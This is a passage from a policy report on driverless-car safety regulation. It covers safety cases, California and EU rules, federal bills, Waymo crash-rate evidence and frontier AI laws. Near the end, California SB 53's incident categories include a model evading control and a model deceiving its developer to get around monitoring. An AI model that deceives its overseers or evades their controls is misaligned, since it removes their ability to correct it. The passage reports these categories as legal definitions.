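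His argument about the law is stronger. An NHTSA recall covers vehicles with the same defective design, so the Cruise recall applied only to Cruise. No rule required Waymo or Zoox to test whether their cars would also drive off with a person underneath. Aviation regulators can define an unsafe condition and make every affected operator deal with it. After an Air France jet crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, partly because its pilots held it in a stall, airline pilots around the world had to take high-altitude stall training.

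The crash database is also a poor tool for learning because it excludes near misses and Tesla has redacted the written descriptions of its crashes. Bauranov wants NHTSA to collect reports of events such as emergency braking and remote takeovers, classify incidents under a common system, and order all companies to test for a hazard once one company has revealed it. He also wants a confidential channel like the one NASA has run for aviation since 1976, which lets pilots and controllers report their own close calls without fear of punishment.

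A confidential reporting channel would answer part of Waymo's argument for secrecy, because it would protect the person who reports while letting others learn from the report. It would probably work less well for robotaxis than for airlines. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft for competing airlines, but there are so few robotaxi companies that readers could often guess which one a report was about. An order to test for a known hazard does not depend on anyone volunteering information. After the Cruise recall, such an order could have required every other robotaxi company to show that its cars stay still when someone is trapped underneath.

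## How did safety cases become a legal requirement?

In a safety case, a robotaxi company would have to show that its car is safe, ideally before it hurts anyone. For example, the company would have to show that the car stays still when a person is trapped underneath. In 2017 the US government asked companies for a much weaker document, which was voluntary. California has required a description of a safety case since April 2026, and two bills in Congress would require safety cases nationally.

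### A pedestrian behind a parked van

A real safety case covers many hazards but uses the same method for each. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) describe this method in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*. A claim asserts something about the system, and a claim that nobody justifies is an assumption. Evidence is factual material that supports a claim, and an argument explains why the evidence is enough.

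Suppose a company wants to claim that its car is safe around parked vans. That claim is too vague to test, and it is false if read literally, because no moving car can avoid someone who steps out a metre in front of it. So the company specifies that, on a dry street, the car will stop before it hits a pedestrian who comes into view from behind a parked van at least 8 metres ahead.

The distance the car needs is

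speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration).

A car travelling at 25 mph needs 16 metres to stop and would hit the pedestrian at about 22 mph. At 15 mph it needs 7.1 metres and stops in time. Both calculations assume a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared. The company can therefore support its claim with three narrower claims (the test figures are invented).

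| Narrower claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The car slows to 15 mph before it passes a van that blocks its view | Speed records from 2,000 passes | The sensors recognise any vehicle big enough to hide a person |
| It starts braking within 0.5 seconds of the pedestrian coming into view | 600 runs with dummies on a test track, all within the limit | The sensors respond to people as they do to dummies |
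| It brakes at 6 metres per second squared | Brake tests on cars that are due for maintenance | The road is dry |

The argument is that if all three claims hold, the car stops within 7.1 metres, which is less than 8. Bloomfield and colleagues would also want a justification for treating them as sufficient.

The company should state the limits of this evidence. If the 600 runs were independent, a perfect record supports only 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about one in 200. The tests also cover only the kinds of pedestrian that the dummies resembled.

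A defeater is a reason why a claim might not hold. Suppose a car in service takes 0.9 seconds to respond to a woman pushing a bicycle, because the software keeps switching between two labels for her, as Uber's did in Tempe. The car would need 9.8 metres to stop and would hit her at about 10 mph. This observation is a rebutting defeater because it shows that the claim is false. An undercutting defeater gives a reason to doubt the claim without showing that it is false. Someone could have raised one before launch by pointing out that all 600 dummies were upright adults with nothing in their hands.

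The company can fix the software, or lower the passing speed to 12 mph, at which the car can stop in 7.2 metres even with the slower reaction. It can also narrow the claim and keep the cars off streets where the problem is likely. Whichever it chooses, it has to revise the safety case and test again.

### Voluntary reports and published frameworks

Safety cases are much older than driverless cars. British nuclear operators were writing them decades ago. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people, a public inquiry recommended that every offshore operator submit a safety case, and Britain made this a legal requirement in 1992.

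American car regulation had no such tradition. In September 2017 NHTSA published guidance that invited companies testing automated vehicles to release a voluntary safety self-assessment covering twelve subjects, such as cybersecurity and the operational design domain. The agency does not approve or comment on these documents, and companies have tended to submit high-level descriptions of their products, according to Covington. A company could describe its simulator without making any claim about what the results proved.

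Only 16 companies had filed an assessment by early 2019. Uber filed its assessment in November 2018, eight months after the Tempe crash. In 2019, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require assessments from companies that test on public roads and that it evaluate them, but filing is still voluntary.

Uber went further in 2019 and published a framework for a full safety case. Its top claim was that Uber's self-driving vehicles were acceptably safe to operate on public roads. To support that claim, Uber had to show that the vehicles were proficient in normal driving, fail-safe when something broke, continuously improving, resilient to misuse, and trustworthy. Because the framework only outlined these claims, the public could see what Uber intended to prove but not whether it had proved it.

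In April 2020, the safety organisation UL published UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous products. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, led the drafting. The standard requires a safety case that addresses its long lists of hazards and pitfalls, and an independent assessment of that case. It does not specify how well a car must drive. Bloomfield and colleagues place it in a wider trend towards setting goals for new technologies and letting developers choose how to show they have met them.

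Aurora bought Uber's self-driving unit in January 2021 and published its own framework that August, under the same five headings. Waymo described its safety methods in 2020. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023) explains how Waymo decides that a system presents no unreasonable risk. The company considers the car's hardware and software architecture, its behaviour on the road and its operation in service.

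The method clearly came from nuclear, aviation and defence engineers, who had developed the ideas used in all these frameworks long before. Uber published first because it needed to regain the trust of officials and the public after the Tempe crash. Aurora inherited part of its version from Uber.

The effect of liability is harder to assess. A company sued after a crash can use a careful safety case to show that it took precautions, but the injured person's lawyers can search the same document for hazards the company knew about. That may be one reason companies published outlines and kept the evidence to themselves. The law had little direct influence at this stage because no American regulator required a safety case, but a company that expected to need permits could still see an advantage in having one ready.

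### What California asks for

California's rule largely turned existing industry practice into law. The California DMV took the rule's core topics from the best practices of the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group. Companies like Aurora and Waymo had already done much of the work, while a newcomer has to build a whole safety case before it can apply.

Under the January draft of the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the safety case must show that the system poses no "unreasonable risk", and the company's description of it must address five areas.

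| Area | The danger it covers | An example at the parked van |
|---|---|---|
| Functional safety | A part fails | A sensor stops working as the car approaches |
| Safety of the intended function | Everything works as designed, but the design is not good enough | The car is programmed to pass at 25 mph |
| AI safety | Risks particular to machine learning | The training images included few people pushing bicycles |
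| Cybersecurity | Someone interferes with the system | An intruder sends a false command to accelerate |
| Operational safety | The people and procedures around the car fail | A depot sends out a car with worn brakes |

The draft also lists 14 core elements, from maintenance to what happens after a crash. For example, a company that uses remote assistants must state the average and maximum delay on the link to the car, and describe how it tested that the service still works with those delays. It must also explain how it manages safety risks, with examples of incidents it detected and how it responded. Before the Tempe crash, Uber would have struggled to give a convincing explanation of how it managed safety risks.

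For deployment, California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the company to address each of the five areas "in accordance with relevant standards and best practices". The rule does not require a specific standard. The DMV reasoned that no single standard covers all of automated driving, so a company should state which ones it used and how. Some commenters objected that the requirement went further than the definition in UL 4600, but the DMV kept it, as Covington notes.

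The DMV did accept several other changes during drafting. Under the most important one, companies submit a description of the case and the evidence instead of all the evidence, which the department thought could be highly technical and voluminous. This is a reasonable starting point, because a small staff could not read every test log, but it means the company selects what the reviewer sees first. In the van example, the description might mention 600 successful runs with dummies and omit that every dummy was an upright adult. The DMV can ask for more, but only if someone there thinks to ask.

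The DMV may consult outside experts but is not required to. Companies worried that these experts would learn their trade secrets, and the DMV replied that the experts' contracts require them to keep the material confidential.

The DMV also dropped a proposal that would have required companies to file an updated safety case within ten business days of any material change to its core elements. Companies had said that the meaning of "material" was unclear and that reporting every change would be burdensome. A company now describes its case when it applies for a permit or when the DMV asks. It must update the case to make any of the seven changes that need approval, such as entering a new area. Driverless testing permits also come up for renewal every two years.

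Between applications, a company would not automatically have to tell the DMV that a claim in its filed description had become false. For example, the claim about parked vans would become false if a software update lengthened the car's reaction time from 0.5 to 0.9 seconds. The complaint about the word "material" was fair, but the DMV could have addressed it by defining a material change as one that makes a claim in the filed description false. A company that maintains its safety case properly would have to identify such changes anyway.

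### Type approval and the UN rules

The EU adopted its rules for fully automated vehicles in August 2022 as Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. The manufacturer has to show that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks, document its safety concept, and run a safety management system. The documented safety concept serves much the same purpose as a safety case. The approval authority or its technical service audits the management system, checks the documents and tests the vehicle. The manufacturer must keep reporting on safety after the vehicle enters service.

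The regulation also includes an indicative figure for the acceptable level of risk when bringing a system to market: one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 30 mph, that is one death per 300 million miles, nearly four times the distance per death in ordinary American driving.

No company could show that it met the target by driving alone before launch. To be 95 percent confident of meeting it, a fleet would need about 30 million hours without a single death. A thousand cars running day and night would take almost three and a half years, and any significant change to the software would raise doubts about whether the earlier hours still counted. The company therefore has to combine road miles with simulation, track tests and engineering analysis, and explain why together they show that the target is met. Officials still have to judge that explanation, even with a numerical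 target.

The UN rules approved in June 2026 explicitly use the safety case, along with an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, physical tests and monitoring in service. If the United States adopted the global version of the rules, it could apply the same technical requirements through self-certification, and the manufacturer, rather than an authority, would decide whether its safety case was good enough.

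### The SELF DRIVE Act

The main federal bill would do roughly that. Representatives Bob Latta and Debbie Dingell released a draft of the SELF DRIVE Act in January 2026, and it later became H.R. 7390, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. It would be the first federal statute dedicated to automated vehicle safety, as Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes. Congress did not enact earlier versions in 2017 and 2021.

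The January draft, reproduced in the U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), would bar manufacturers from selling an ADS, or a vehicle equipped with one, without a safety case. The case would have to describe the hardware, software and operational design domain, the methods used to find hazards, and the criteria for accepting the results. It would also have to explain how the vehicle meets a list of competencies, such as detecting pedestrians and school buses, obeying traffic law and reaching a safe stop.

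The manufacturer would certify its own vehicle and give the safety case to NHTSA on request. The agency would not approve it beforehand, and it might never read the case for a particular vehicle unless something went wrong.

The draft lets companies leave out important information about their safety management, how they check software changes before release, how they monitor vehicles in service and what they have learned from incidents. California requires a description of safety management. Making that description optional is a serious weakness, since the NTSB found that poor safety management had contributed to the Tempe crash.

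The draft is stricter about updates than California's rule, however. NHTSA would have to issue a standard by 30 September 2027 requiring a safety case for each version of an ADS. If "version" covers every software release, a company would need to revise its case far more often than California requires. If the government missed the deadline, it would only have to explain the delay to Congress and set a new date.

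The preemption clause would stop states from prohibiting the manufacture, sale or import of an ADS-equipped vehicle if its manufacturer has developed a safety case. Sidley expects the bill to override much of the existing state regulation, but notes that states might keep their power over vehicles already in use, including the power to revoke an operating licence. California could reasonably argue that its permits would survive because they govern driving on public roads, not manufacture, sale or import. A company would argue that keeping a car off the road effectively prohibits its sale, and a court would have to decide.

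The bill would also replace NHTSA's Standing General Order with a national crash database and require quarterly mileage reports for at least five years. State agencies could use the database but could not demand crash reports that it already covers.

### The truck provisions of the BUILD America 250 Act

The leaders of the House transportation committee introduced the second bill, a five-year, $580 billion transport funding package, in May 2026, according to the counties' association NACo (2026). Its automation provisions cover commercial vehicles of at least 10,001 pounds, large passenger vehicles and vehicles that carry hazardous materials, but not most robotaxis.

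A manufacturer would again certify its own vehicle on the basis of a safety case. But here the case would have to support the conclusion that the vehicle is at least as safe as a commercial vehicle with a human driver, according to Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* (2026). Germany sets much the same standard for driverless vehicles, and there too it is unclear which human drivers the vehicle should be compared with.

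Under the bill, the manufacturer of a Level 4 or 5 vehicle would normally take on the duties of a human driver while the system drives. This would give the manufacturer a financial reason to find flaws in its safety case, because it would often have to pay for the resulting crashes. The bill would also require a person on board school buses and vehicles carrying hazardous materials, however good the safety case is.

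The bill's preemption is narrower than the SELF DRIVE Act's. The Department of Transportation can already set aside a state rule on commercial vehicle safety that goes further than the federal one, if the state rule has no safety benefit, conflicts with the federal rule or unreasonably burdens interstate commerce. The bill would clarify that this power covers automated vehicles. California's requirement of a million test miles for trucks would be an obvious target. But the department has rarely used the power. When a court upheld its earlier decision about drivers' rest breaks, the court deferred to the department's reading of the statute, which courts no longer have to do.

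| Rule | Standard the system must meet | Who decides before the vehicle enters service |
|---|---|---|
| California, 2026 | No unreasonable risk | The DMV |
| EU, 2022 | No unreasonable safety risk | An approval authority, after audits and tests |
| SELF DRIVE Act, January 2026 draft | Meets the needs of motor vehicle safety | The manufacturer |
| BUILD America 250 Act, trucks | At least as safe as a human-driven vehicle | The manufacturer |

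Neither bill is law. The SELF DRIVE Act was still pending when Sidley wrote about the truck provisions in the spring. The House committee approved the BUILD America 250 Act on 22 May, but senators were still writing their own version in mid-June, according to Roll Call's *‘Time’s a-ticking’ on highway bill, senators acknowledge* (2026). Davis (2026), writing for a campaign group that opposes the bill, reported in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* that the full House has never voted on it and probably won't before the new Congress in January. Any bill not passed by then will lapse. But Rick Larsen, who is expected to chair the House committee from January, wants to start the next negotiations from the same text, so the truck provisions could well return.

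### Can officials catch a bad safety case?

The most common complaint about safety cases is that they turn into paperwork. The worst example is probably the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had been completed the year before. An official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had set out to document that. They left many hazards open or unclassified, and missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft.

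A driverless car company faces the same temptation, particularly if it needs the permit to satisfy its investors. Giving someone the job of looking for defeaters is a partial remedy, but it works only if that person can delay a launch. The other remedy is to compare the safety case's claims with what happens on the road. California can do this better than the Nimrod's reviewers could, because it now receives monthly data on failures and can demand video of an incident.

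California's November order against Waymo follows the same logic, whether or not the DMV thought of it that way. Three of the company's cars drove into the same closure, which refuted any claim that they could handle freeway construction zones.

Weak reviewers are a harder problem. A state licensing department has to assess machine learning systems that very few people outside the industry understand, and many of those people have worked for the companies or hope to. The $3,275 the DMV charges to process a deployment application would not pay for much of an outside expert's time. A reviewer who mostly checks that all 14 elements are present could approve a safety case or send it back based on how well it is written rather than whether its argument is sound.

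Supporters can reply that much of the benefit comes before any official reads the document. An engineer who has to write down why 600 runs with dummies are enough may notice that none of the dummies had a bicycle. This is plausible, but it depends on the company's good faith, and a regulator is needed most when that is missing. UL 4600's independent assessment and the EU's own vehicle tests are stronger safeguards. California could similarly require every applicant for a first driverless permit to pay for an outside review.

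Sidley objects that the SELF DRIVE Act's terms may be too vague to enforce. Federal vehicle safety standards must be stated in objective terms, and courts apply that requirement strictly. The bill's competencies depend on words such as "appropriately", "sufficient" and "relevant", which a reasonable manufacturer and regulator can interpret differently. If NHTSA rejected a safety case, the manufacturer could argue that the standard did not make clear what was required.

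Defenders of open terms usually argue that precise ones would test too little. For example, a rule could require every car to stop for a dummy that appears 8 metres ahead when the car is travelling at 15 mph. Companies would make sure their cars passed, but passing would not show how the cars would respond to a woman pushing a bicycle in the rain. A law could combine a few fixed tests for common dangers with a safety case for everything else. NHTSA's planned tests of driving behaviour could provide the fixed tests.

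The effect of vague wording also depends on whether the company or the regulator has to make the case. In California, the company must satisfy the DMV before it starts, so an unclear standard mostly favours the regulator by giving officials a lot of discretion. Under federal self-certification, the cars are already on the road and NHTSA has to show that the manufacturer's judgement was wrong, so the same wording could leave the agency with a requirement it can rarely enforce.

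## Is there evidence that these laws made driving safer?

A safety case is partly a forecast, which crash records can test. Waymo's driverless cars have now driven far enough for such a test. They crash much less often than human drivers in the same cities, and researchers outside the company agree. It is much harder to tell whether the permit laws contributed to this, and no known study measures their effect on crash rates.

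### Waymo against human drivers

Waymo calculates that through June 2026 its cars drove 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent below Waymo's benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers. Over the whole distance, that is roughly 180 injury crashes, compared with about 1,020 for human drivers at the benchmark rate. The rate of crashes that seriously injured or killed someone was 95 percent below the corresponding benchmark.

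The human benchmark comes from police crash records and traffic counts in the same counties, and covers passenger vehicles on the kinds of road that Waymo uses. Human crash rates are higher in dense areas, so Waymo weights the benchmark toward the places where its own cars drive most. It can't adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages.

Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where the company has driven too little for a comparison. It also leaves out crashes in which another vehicle hit a properly parked Waymo or nothing touched the Waymo. Police data exclude such vehicles too, so this keeps the two datasets consistent. But if a Waymo stops abruptly and two cars behind it collide with each other, the comparison misses the crash.

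Waymo did this analysis itself, using methods that its researchers had published in peer-reviewed journals. It also supplied the mileage figure. The crash counts come from reports that federal law requires, and anyone can download the data.

The 82 percent reduction depends partly on a correction for human injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, which Waymo estimates are 32 percent of the total. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74 percent.

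Waymo also counts miles driven with nobody in the car. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared 167 driverless crashes with human ones, and 52 percent of the driverless crashes involved an empty car. Someone was hurt in 14 percent of the empty-car crashes, but in 44 percent of those with a passenger aboard. If all of Waymo's crashes had been as harmful as the ones with passengers, its reduction would be roughly 72 percent, or about 59 percent without the correction for unreported crashes. The 59 percent figure is rough because Jang's sample includes other companies, but it is still a large reduction. Waymo replies that airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes in which an airbag deployed were also down by 82 percent.

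The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged by hand which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found 64 in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. The rate was 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive. That is 68 percent lower, though allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 60 to 76 percent. The rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which is very close to Waymo's own result. The study still relied on Waymo for the mileage.

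Insurance claims also suggest that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, which covered 25.3 million miles and found 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Compared with people driving recent models with modern safety equipment, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent, so the age of ordinary cars explains little of Waymo's advantage.

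Critics object more convincingly that the human average in these comparisons includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. There is no crash rate for careful, sober drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars keep to urban roads the company has mapped in advance. The comparisons also leave out dangerous behaviour that causes no collision. In March 2026 a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, and The Verge Today (2026) points out that such incidents rarely appear in the federal data. The same is true of most of the freeway incursions that led to California's November order.

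For injury crashes on city streets, though, the evidence that Waymo's cars do better than the average driver is strong.

### Other companies

These results don't extend to driverless cars in general. Companies have to report crashes to NHTSA but not mileage, and in July 2026 IIHS said that only Waymo published its driverless miles voluntarily. IIHS researchers counted 50 police-reportable crashes by Cruise and 10 by Zoox, but could not calculate crash rates without the companies' mileage.

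San Francisco is an exception because California's Public Utilities Commission collected mileage from robotaxi companies and Uber. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) used those figures to compare crash rates on the city's streets, excluding freeways.

| Fleet | Miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, human drivers, 2020 | 139 million | 2,158 | 15.5 |
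| Waymo, driverless, 2022–23 | 994,842 | 14 | 14.1 |
| Cruise, driverless, free rides, 2022–23 | 461,045 | 27 | 58.6 |
| Cruise, driverless, paid rides, 2022–23 | 266,021 | 17 | 63.9 |

Most of the driverless crashes were minor. None of Waymo's and only two of Cruise's injured anyone. The comparison with Uber is unreliable because robotaxi companies had to report every crash, however minor, and Uber drivers may not have done so. Chen and Shladover also consider the samples too small to show whether the systems were safer than human drivers. The difference in crash rates between Waymo and Cruise is more informative. If their true rates had been equal, Waymo would have had about 34 of their 58 crashes, but it had 14. Chance can't plausibly explain that difference, although the companies may have driven at different hours or in different neighbourhoods.

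Jang included companies that publish no mileage by looking at what kinds of crash their vehicles have. In rear-end crashes between human drivers, there is one striking vehicle for each one struck. In the more serious rear-end crashes, automated vehicles were the striking vehicle only about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck. Without Waymo, the figure was 14, but the margin of error ran from 0 to 45. Other companies' cars therefore probably also avoid running into the vehicle ahead. This measure doesn't show how often the cars crash overall, and it would make a car that brakes too sharply look safer because that car would be hit from behind more often.

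### What 100,000 test miles can show

California's minimum for light vehicles is 50,000 test miles with a driver and 50,000 without one. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), RAND Corporation researchers Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to prove its safety by mileage alone.

Let F be the chance of a death in any one mile. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then (1 − F)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that a fleet's death rate is no higher than F, it has to drive so far without a death that a fleet with that rate would have managed it only 5 percent of the time. That distance is

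n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − F).

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Waymo's total is now close to that distance, but the calculation assumes no deaths. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. The national death rate also includes rural roads and freeways, so it is a poor benchmark for city taxis. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare deaths separately.

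The same formula shows that a perfect record over 100,000 miles would prove little. This table uses Kalra and Paddock's national death and injury rates, and the IIHS crash rate for human drivers in Waymo's cities.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without one needed to show a fleet is no worse | Highest rate that 100,000 miles without one leaves plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | About 2,750 times the human rate |
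| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 39 times |
| Police-reported crash | 406 | 740,000 | 7 times |

A fleet with a fatality rate a hundred times that of human drivers would still have a 90 percent chance of completing the 100,000 miles without killing anyone. A test driver is also there to prevent crashes for the first half of those miles.

Driving 100,000 miles is likely to reveal common faults but not rare ones. A fault that occurs every 5,000 miles on average would appear about 20 times. One that occurs every 33,000 miles has a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once, but one that occurs every million miles has only about a 10 percent chance.

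A mileage minimum can screen out a system that fails often, or a company that can't keep a few cars running for months. At the rate in Chen and Shladover's data, Cruise would have had about six crashes in 100,000 miles, enough for an official to start asking questions. But the rule sets no maximum number of crashes, so they would matter only if an official did ask. Cruise had driven far more than 100,000 test miles before it carried paying passengers, so the minimum alone would not have kept it off the road.

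### Did the laws have an effect?

Many state laws called for studies of automated driving, but when Brookings reviewed them, no state had published its findings. Comparing total crashes in states with and without permit laws can't yet show whether the laws made driving safer, because there are too few driverless cars. From 2021 to 2024, people drove about 222 billion miles in the areas that IIHS studied, roughly 4,400 for every driverless Waymo mile, so the crash total would have barely changed even if Waymo had never crashed.

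Comparing driverless cars under different laws is more promising, but it mostly means comparing Waymo with itself.

| City | State approval before driverless service | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo's estimate of the reduction | IIHS estimate for all police-reportable crashes, 2021–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Permits | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 35% |
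| Los Angeles | Permits | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 71% |
| Phoenix | None, only a written statement | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 76% |
| Austin | None until 2026 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 4% increase, from a small sample |

Results from the four cities do not suggest that California's strict permits made the cars safer. On Waymo's figures, San Francisco has the largest reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers, and the other Californian city has the smallest. San Francisco ranks third on the IIHS measure, which also counts crashes without injuries. These percentages depend heavily on how dangerous ordinary driving is in each city, because Waymo's own injury rate varies much less between cities than the human benchmark does.

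The table does not show that permits are useless either. Waymo develops one driving system for all its cities, so any fix California required would also protect people in Phoenix, and comparing the two places would not reveal the benefit. California's November order, for example, affected freeway rides in other states. Waymo also chose these cities, so differences between them may reflect its choices rather than the law.

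Comparing the periods before and after a law is no easier, because the software keeps changing. A drop in crashes could reflect a better release rather than the law, and Waymo's headline figures pool every version it has used. NHTSA's 2021 crash reporting order applied in every state at once, so there is no comparison group of companies not covered by it. California's 2026 rules are too new to have produced much data.

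Cruise held the same kinds of California permit as Waymo but crashed about four times as often, so passing the permit process evidently did not guarantee a low crash rate. However, the DMV's suspension of Cruise in October 2023 took the driverless fleet with the higher crash rate off the road. This is probably the clearest example of one of these laws reducing danger, though nobody has estimated how many crashes the suspension prevented.

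The laws could also have led to more deaths by delaying a safer technology. Waymo cites a RAND study which found that deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much better ones. By Waymo's figures, its cars have avoided about 840 injury crashes. A statute deserves some credit or blame, depending on whether it sped up or delayed the cars' deployment.

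That argument is sound if officials know which cars are safer, but at the time they did not. A regulator that sped up Waymo's deployment because of its 2019 disengagement rate would have sped up Cruise's as well.

### How reporting laws made the comparisons possible

The laws contributed more clearly to what people know about safety. Waymo's analysis, the IIHS study and Jang's all start from the crash reports that NHTSA requires. Without that requirement, outsiders would have had to trust each company to count its own crashes.

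The reports are hard to use, however. Jang reduced 3,773 filings to 2,450 distinct, relevant crashes. Companies record an empty driver's seat differently. Waymo enters no driver, while Cruise entered a remote one, so a researcher who selects only "no driver" gets almost only Waymo crashes. The companies also write the crash descriptions, and when Jang had a language model read them, it identified the automated car as the striking vehicle in only 7 of the 26 crashes where the recorded contact points showed that it was. Teoh and colleagues read every description by hand, which they call unsustainable as fleets grow.

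The missing mileage is the more serious problem. In an April 2026 letter, IIHS (2026) asked NHTSA to require monthly mileage by location from every fleet, keep one up-to-date record per crash and stop companies from redacting entire descriptions. In the San Francisco comparison, Cruise's high crash rate came to light only because a state agency had collected mileage data. Even there, Uber and Lyft redacted so much of their later data that Chen and Shladover had to use Uber's figures from 2020, a pandemic year.

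California's new monthly mileage reports could help if the DMV publishes them. Elsewhere in the country, outsiders depend on companies to volunteer their mileage, and a company with a poor crash rate has little reason to do so.

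## What do frontier AI laws require?

Developers did not need a permit to train or release an AI model before the first frontier AI laws, and they still don't. They could be sued or prosecuted for harm, like any company, but AI had no equivalent of the treaties that required a human driver or the vehicle codes that could be read as banning driverless cars. The AI laws therefore add duties to an activity that was already legal. A company that breaches them usually risks a fine rather than the loss of its right to operate.

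The three most important frontier AI laws in December 2026 are California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act, and the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models. Illinois also has a framework inspired by California's, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report.

### California's SB 53

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required annual outside audits and a kill switch, as Mission Local recounts. He signed a narrower second attempt, SB 53, a year later, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

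California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained or started training a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue.

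A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which is the risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The definition covers incidents in which the model helps to make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime unsupervised or evades control. Among other things, the developer must explain in the framework how it decides that a model is dangerous, uses outside assessors and protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. With each new model, it must also publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments.

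The framework is somewhat like a safety case, but no official has to find it convincing before the company releases the model. The statute also sets no acceptable level of risk. The company chooses its own thresholds and then has to comply with its own framework. In September 2026 a watchdog called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken such a commitment by releasing models without promised assessments of risks such as loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Whether or not the allegation is right, it points to a weakness in the law, because a company can make violations less likely by promising less.

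SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, and does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

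The developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers also send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

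The public sees none of these reports. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes submissions as confidential, and the statute exempts them from public records requests. From January 2027, the office must produce an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information. California's DMV, by contrast, published individual crash reports from companies testing driverless cars.

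The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers have to report incidents, but the penalty clause does not cover them, so they face no fine under the act if they fail to report. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

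*The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that state AI laws do not specify what investigation must follow an incident or what evidence a developer must keep. This matters because regulators learned what Cruise's car had done from video, not from the company's written reports. An SB 53 report needs only the incident's date, the reason it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use.

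In September 2026, California Governor Newsom signed one law that sets criteria for independent AI verification organisations and another that creates a register of AI auditors by 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that he then ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules that revive parts of a bill he had vetoed.

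### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul approved the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and she signed the final version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The amendments brought the act much closer to SB 53. The two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The main difference is the deadline for reporting an incident, which is 72 hours in New York (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Reports go to the state's Department of Financial Services.

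A new office in that department will administer the act and can write regulations. This rulemaking power may matter more than the shorter deadline. California's DMV used a similar power to create its whole permit system, including the 2026 safety case rule.

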